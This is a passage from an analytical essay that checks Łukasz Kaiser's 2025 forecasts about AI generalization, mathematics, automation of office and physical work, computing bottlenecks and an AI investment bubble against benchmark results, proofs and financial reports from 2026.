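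LeCun's remedy is a system that learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. A model that tries to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. One that predicts a summary can ignore the leaves and learn that a dropped ball will fall. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at a new company.

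Kaiser and LeCun agree that the physical world is hard for present models. TeamDay reports that Kaiser expected AI to automate work on a screen quickly and physical work later. But LeCun wanted a new architecture, while Kaiser in 2025 wanted better training. None of the three sceptics appears to have answered Kaiser by name.

### Scores since the interviews

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to measure generalization directly. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the designers try to make every rule unfamiliar. Moonshots' *GPT 5.2 Release, Corporate Collapse in 2026, and 1.1M Job Loss* (2025) reports that the score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 17.6 to 52.9 per cent with GPT-5.2, within weeks of Kaiser's interview with Turck. In February 2026 Google reported 84.6 per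 cent for a version of Gemini 3, above the average of about 60 per cent for the people who took the test.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot infer new rules. It doesn't refute Sutskever's suspicion, because a developer can generate many similar puzzles for a model to practise on, and Moonshots interprets the jump as a sign of heavy post-training. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. People could finish all of them, but the leading models that month scored below 1 per cent. Those models were much weaker than the ones on sale by December.

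The grids are also weak evidence about the dots, because language models usually receive them as rows of numbers and don't have to see anything. BabyVision, a January 2026 benchmark, is closer to Kaiser's exercise. It has 388 visual questions that depend as little as possible on language, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting which shape differs. Adults averaged 94.1 per cent, while the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7, below a group of six-year-olds. So at the start of 2026 models did have the weakness Kaiser had pointed to, and it extended well beyond one page of a children's book.

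Progress was much faster where a machine could check the work. At the forum in October 2025, a mathematician asked when ChatGPT would work with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Kaiser said that the model had probably seen very little Lean in training, and that he hoped it would improve within a few months. A year later, OpenAI was publishing AI-written proofs of famous conjectures together with Lean versions. This fits Kaiser's account of the limits well, because a proof checker is about as reliable as a source of reward can be.

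### Kaiser's doubts in 2026

After leaving OpenAI, Kaiser discussed the same problems with Jacob Effron, the host of Unsupervised Learning. They begin by comparing Transformers with human learning, then turn to generalization in the physical world. They spend nearly ten minutes on reinforcement learning beyond verifiable tasks, and a later part is titled "Multimodal Is Still Missing Something", referring to models that handle pictures and sound as well as text. These problems evidently remained open after a year of rapid progress.

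His view of the architecture seems to have shifted. In 2025 he looked for the remedy mainly in training. In the later conversation, according to Unsupervised Learning, he was unsure whether Transformers can generalize the way people do, and he and Effron discussed what might come after them. That brings him somewhat closer to LeCun, though he is still far from calling language models a dead end. The shift also suits his role as an adviser to Pathway, which is trying to replace the Transformer, but the doubt was already present in the Berkeley story, before he had left OpenAI.

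## Third case: the forecast of sharp improvement and the question of a bubble

Kaiser had doubts about generalization but still predicted fast progress. In the autumn of 2025 he made five testable forecasts, and he was much surer of some than of others.

| Forecast | Where he made it | How sure he sounded |
|---|---|---|
| No AI winter is coming | Hernandez interview | Fairly sure ("I don't think") |
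| AI will improve very sharply in a year or two | Hernandez interview | Thought it possible ("may") |
| AI will automate computer tasks before physical ones | Hernandez interview | Sure; reasoning models could probably do most computer tasks already |
| GPUs and energy are the ultimate bottleneck, and new capacity will not sit idle | Hernandez interview | Very sure ("I do not worry") |
| ChatGPT will handle the proof checker Lean well | OpenAI Forum, 6 October | Expected it of coming versions, hoped for it within a few months |

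(GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computation.)

The second forecast commits Kaiser to very little. "May" could mean a chance of 20 per cent or 80, and he named no score or task that would count as very sharp improvement. TeamDay quotes him calling the prospect "something to almost be a little scared of", which people seldom say about a remote possibility. The interview was probably public by mid-November 2025, so his two years run until late 2027, and only the first has passed.

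### A year of mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and had solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

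Measuring from July slightly favours a forecast made in November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored about 19 per cent, so some of the gain came before most people heard Kaiser's prediction. Going from 19 to nearly 98 per cent in ten months is still a very sharp improvement.

Benjamin Todd, a writer more bullish on AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Kaiser's forecast held up better than Todd's, but it was also much harder to get wrong.

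Open conjectures are a better test than a benchmark because nobody knows the answers in advance. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result settles two other central conjectures of analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

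Earlier that month the company had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing exactly. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, which is very different from retrieving a solution somebody had already written down.

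A November proof shows that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices can be done in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations but no fewer. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Lean confirms the exponent here too. Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean check, whereas outsiders could not check much of Kaiser's evidence in 2025.

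Kaiser's forecast about Lean itself is harder to grade because of its deadline of a "few months". Kaiser told the forum that ChatGPT could run Python and so ought to be able to install Lean. He also said that he was not deeply involved in OpenAI's releases, and that the company had many fans of Lean. Other companies met the deadline. Turck, in *The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck*, credits AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math that works with Lean, with 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam, the hardest mathematics contest for American undergraduates. But when GPT-5.2 helped solve one of Paul Erdős's open problems in January 2026, another company's system, Harmonic's Aristotle, wrote the Lean proof. OpenAI had clearly caught up by October, so Kaiser was right about the direction and perhaps a few months early.

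None of this confirms his explanation for the improvement. He expected it to come from reasoning models climbing their S-curve with the help of new computing capacity, but the scores would look the same if most of the gains had come from better pre-training.

### Tasks on a computer

Kaiser did not expect AI to replace whole occupations at once, but he thought it was quickly taking over the tasks that fill an office day, such as clicking, writing and programming. Programming was his main example. According to TeamDay, he said AI had gone from adequate to a real help with it in about three months, and that half the time people now asked Codex to write the code first.

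Outside programmers noticed a change soon afterwards. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about language models, called GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 an inflection point, where modest improvements had suddenly made it possible to solve many harder coding problems. Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, a summary of an interview with Jakub Pachocki, reports that Codex was doing most of the coding inside OpenAI by the spring. Pachocki aimed for a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

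Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The figures come from a securities filing, where a false statement can bring legal penalties, so they deserve more trust than figures in a blog post.

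But 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software, and an engineer who tells Claude what to build and then reviews the result is still doing much of the job. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to estimate something closer to the whole job. By that estimate, which relies on ratings from the company's own models, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. So Kaiser's distinction between tasks and jobs held up, but the gap between them was closing fast.

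Kaiser's own tenfold gain in productivity is weaker evidence. The number appears in Unsupervised Learning's description of the episode and may be a loose paraphrase. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a July 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much the tools help them.

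If a fraction f of a person's work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. A researcher who spends 70 per cent of the week programming would therefore work about 3.3 times faster if AI made the programming instant. For a tenfold gain, everything AI doesn't speed up, including thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments to finish, must have taken less than a tenth of the original time. That is possible for someone who mostly writes and tests small neural networks, but few office workers have such a job.

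All these figures concern programming, which supplies verifiable data. Kaiser's forecast also covered ordinary office work, much of which does not supply such data, and there is less evidence on that part of the forecast.

### Tasks in the physical world

Robot makers have at least learned to build robots in quantity. AI For Humans' *Robots Are Having Their ChatGPT Moment. Here's Proof* describes a new factory where 1X aims to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. It also describes a rival, Figure, that builds one an hour, which would be 8,760 a year if it ran day and night.

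Production figures don't show whether the robots can do housework. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, Neo, in October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched it take about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with a person controlling it remotely through a headset. Jan Liphardt, who runs the robot-software company OpenMind, told Koetsier in *Robots won't do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt* that hands remain one of the hardest unsolved problems in robotics and that folding laundry is far harder than it looks. The early uses he favours (companionship, tutoring, home security and noticing when an elderly parent falls) require almost no manual skill.

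An executive whose software is better suited to robots that talk than to robots that fold laundry is not neutral. Still, no household robot has had an effect close to that of Codex and Claude on programming, so Kaiser's ordering looks right. Driverless taxis are the obvious exception, and they took well over a decade of work.

### Processors or ideas

Kaiser argued that the bottleneck was GPUs, since laboratories had more good ideas than they could try. He said Altman was getting about as many GPUs as anyone could, and he dismissed the worry that OpenAI wouldn't be able to use them all.

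*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 account by Jared Kaplan, seems at first to contradict this. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022.

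Better algorithms can make up a difference of that size quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, double the rate in Forethought's analysis. At the sixfold rate, a training run of 10^26 operations can match one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. So a shortage of GPUs can hold back progress even when the finished model is cheap to train.

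Kaplan's account therefore supports Kaiser on the value of GPUs, but it weakens the idea that capability grows roughly in proportion to the data centres. It also fits the framework of Kaiser's forum talk, in which each advance comes from making a more powerful kind of model trainable.

The other half of his claim, that new capacity would be used, was a safe prediction, because a laboratory with spare GPUs can always run another experiment or let free users ask longer questions. Using the capacity does not guarantee that customers will pay enough for the results to cover the cost of the chips, and by the time of the interview this worried many people.

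### Why a bubble is not a plateau

A technology plateaus when it stops improving, whereas a bubble exists when investors pay more for companies, or lend more to them, than their eventual profits can justify. Commentators in 2025 often treated evidence of one as evidence of the other, and the disappointing launch of GPT-5 encouraged this.

At a dinner with journalists that August, Altman said that AI was "for sure" in a bubble and that investors as a whole were overexcited, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. *Bubbles can still change the world*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that both could well be true, since canals, railways and the internet all had crashes and changed society anyway. It added that a slowdown in the technology would change that assessment.

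OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, took the same view in September. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief*, reports that he expected many people to lose a lot of money. Taylor compared the AI boom to the dotcom boom, which produced Amazon and Google as well as Pets.com and Webvan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chairman Bret Taylor says AI is both a massive opportunity*. These admissions are less damaging to OpenAI than they seem, because Altman and Taylor presumably both expected the company to succeed as Amazon did.

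Some investors took comfort in calling AI a "good" industrial bubble, the kind that leaves useful equipment behind, rather than a purely speculative one. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, thought the boom was probably both, and noted that the IMF, the Bank of England and several large banks were warning of valuations not seen since the dotcom crash. That reassurance also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s was still carrying traffic decades later, while a GPU may be out of date in five years.

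Ed Zitron, a writer who was among the first to call AI a bubble, based his case on company accounts. Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated topics including Wall Street's dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*. In July 2025, Zitron had calculated that five big technology companies would spend over $560 billion on AI in two years and earn about $35 billion from it. In November, he published leaked figures showing that OpenAI had spent about $8.7 billion in nine months on running its models alone, while he put its revenue at $4.3 billion or more.

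The leak casts doubt on Altman's claim, which Transformer reported in August, that OpenAI made a profit on answering users' questions, but it doesn't quite refute it. Zitron inferred the revenue from payments to Microsoft, which may not reflect all of it, and some of the spending was on people who use ChatGPT for free.

### The money in 2026

Revenue then grew much faster than the sceptics, or almost anyone else, had expected. Todd's October review looked at forecasts of the combined annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

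This is strong evidence against Zitron's claim that customers won't pay, but it doesn't show how much it cost to serve them.

Borrowing also grew, and in late November the Bank of England warned that loans for AI were adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Share prices still looked stretched on some measures, even after recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

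Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Each company's growth then supports the other's valuation, but trouble at one also spreads to the other. If the arrangements are opaque, lenders may not know who is exposed.

Suppose a company borrows $50 billion at 6 per cent to fill a data centre with chips that last five years. It has to repay about $11.9 billion a year, on top of electricity and staff. Better algorithms and competition push down the price of each unit of AI work. If the price falls by two-thirds in a year, the company has to sell three times as much to keep its revenue level. Fast progress brings in new customers but also lowers the price. Which effect is larger depends on the competition, and users may end up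 with most of the benefit.

The price investors paid at the start also matters. A share price already includes the progress that buyers expect, so a company can do brilliantly and still disappoint them. Amazon, Taylor's example of a winner, lost more than 90 per cent of its market value after the peak of December 1999. Anyone who bought at the peak waited about ten years to get their money back, even though the internet did not plateau during that time.

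By the same reasoning, the revenue surprise is good news for people who invested in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, because they probably paid a price that assumed slower growth. It is much less reassuring about people who bought or lent in November 2026, when the news was already public.

Kaiser seems never to have said in 2025 whether AI companies were worth their price. The subject doesn't come up in the forum talk or in TeamDay's account of the Hernandez interview. *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* lists segments on the bottleneck, a possible AI winter and the sceptics, but none on valuations. His closest comment was that he was confident OpenAI would use every GPU, but that wouldn't guarantee that its lenders get repaid.

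His forecasts still depend on financing. If GPUs and energy are the ultimate bottleneck, anything that stops the borrowing also slows the research, and a crash could cause a partial AI winter even without a technical plateau. How severe it would be depends partly on whether Kaplan is right about algorithms. Installed chips would keep working after a crash, probably at lower rents, and a laboratory that can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations could continue for some time without new chips.
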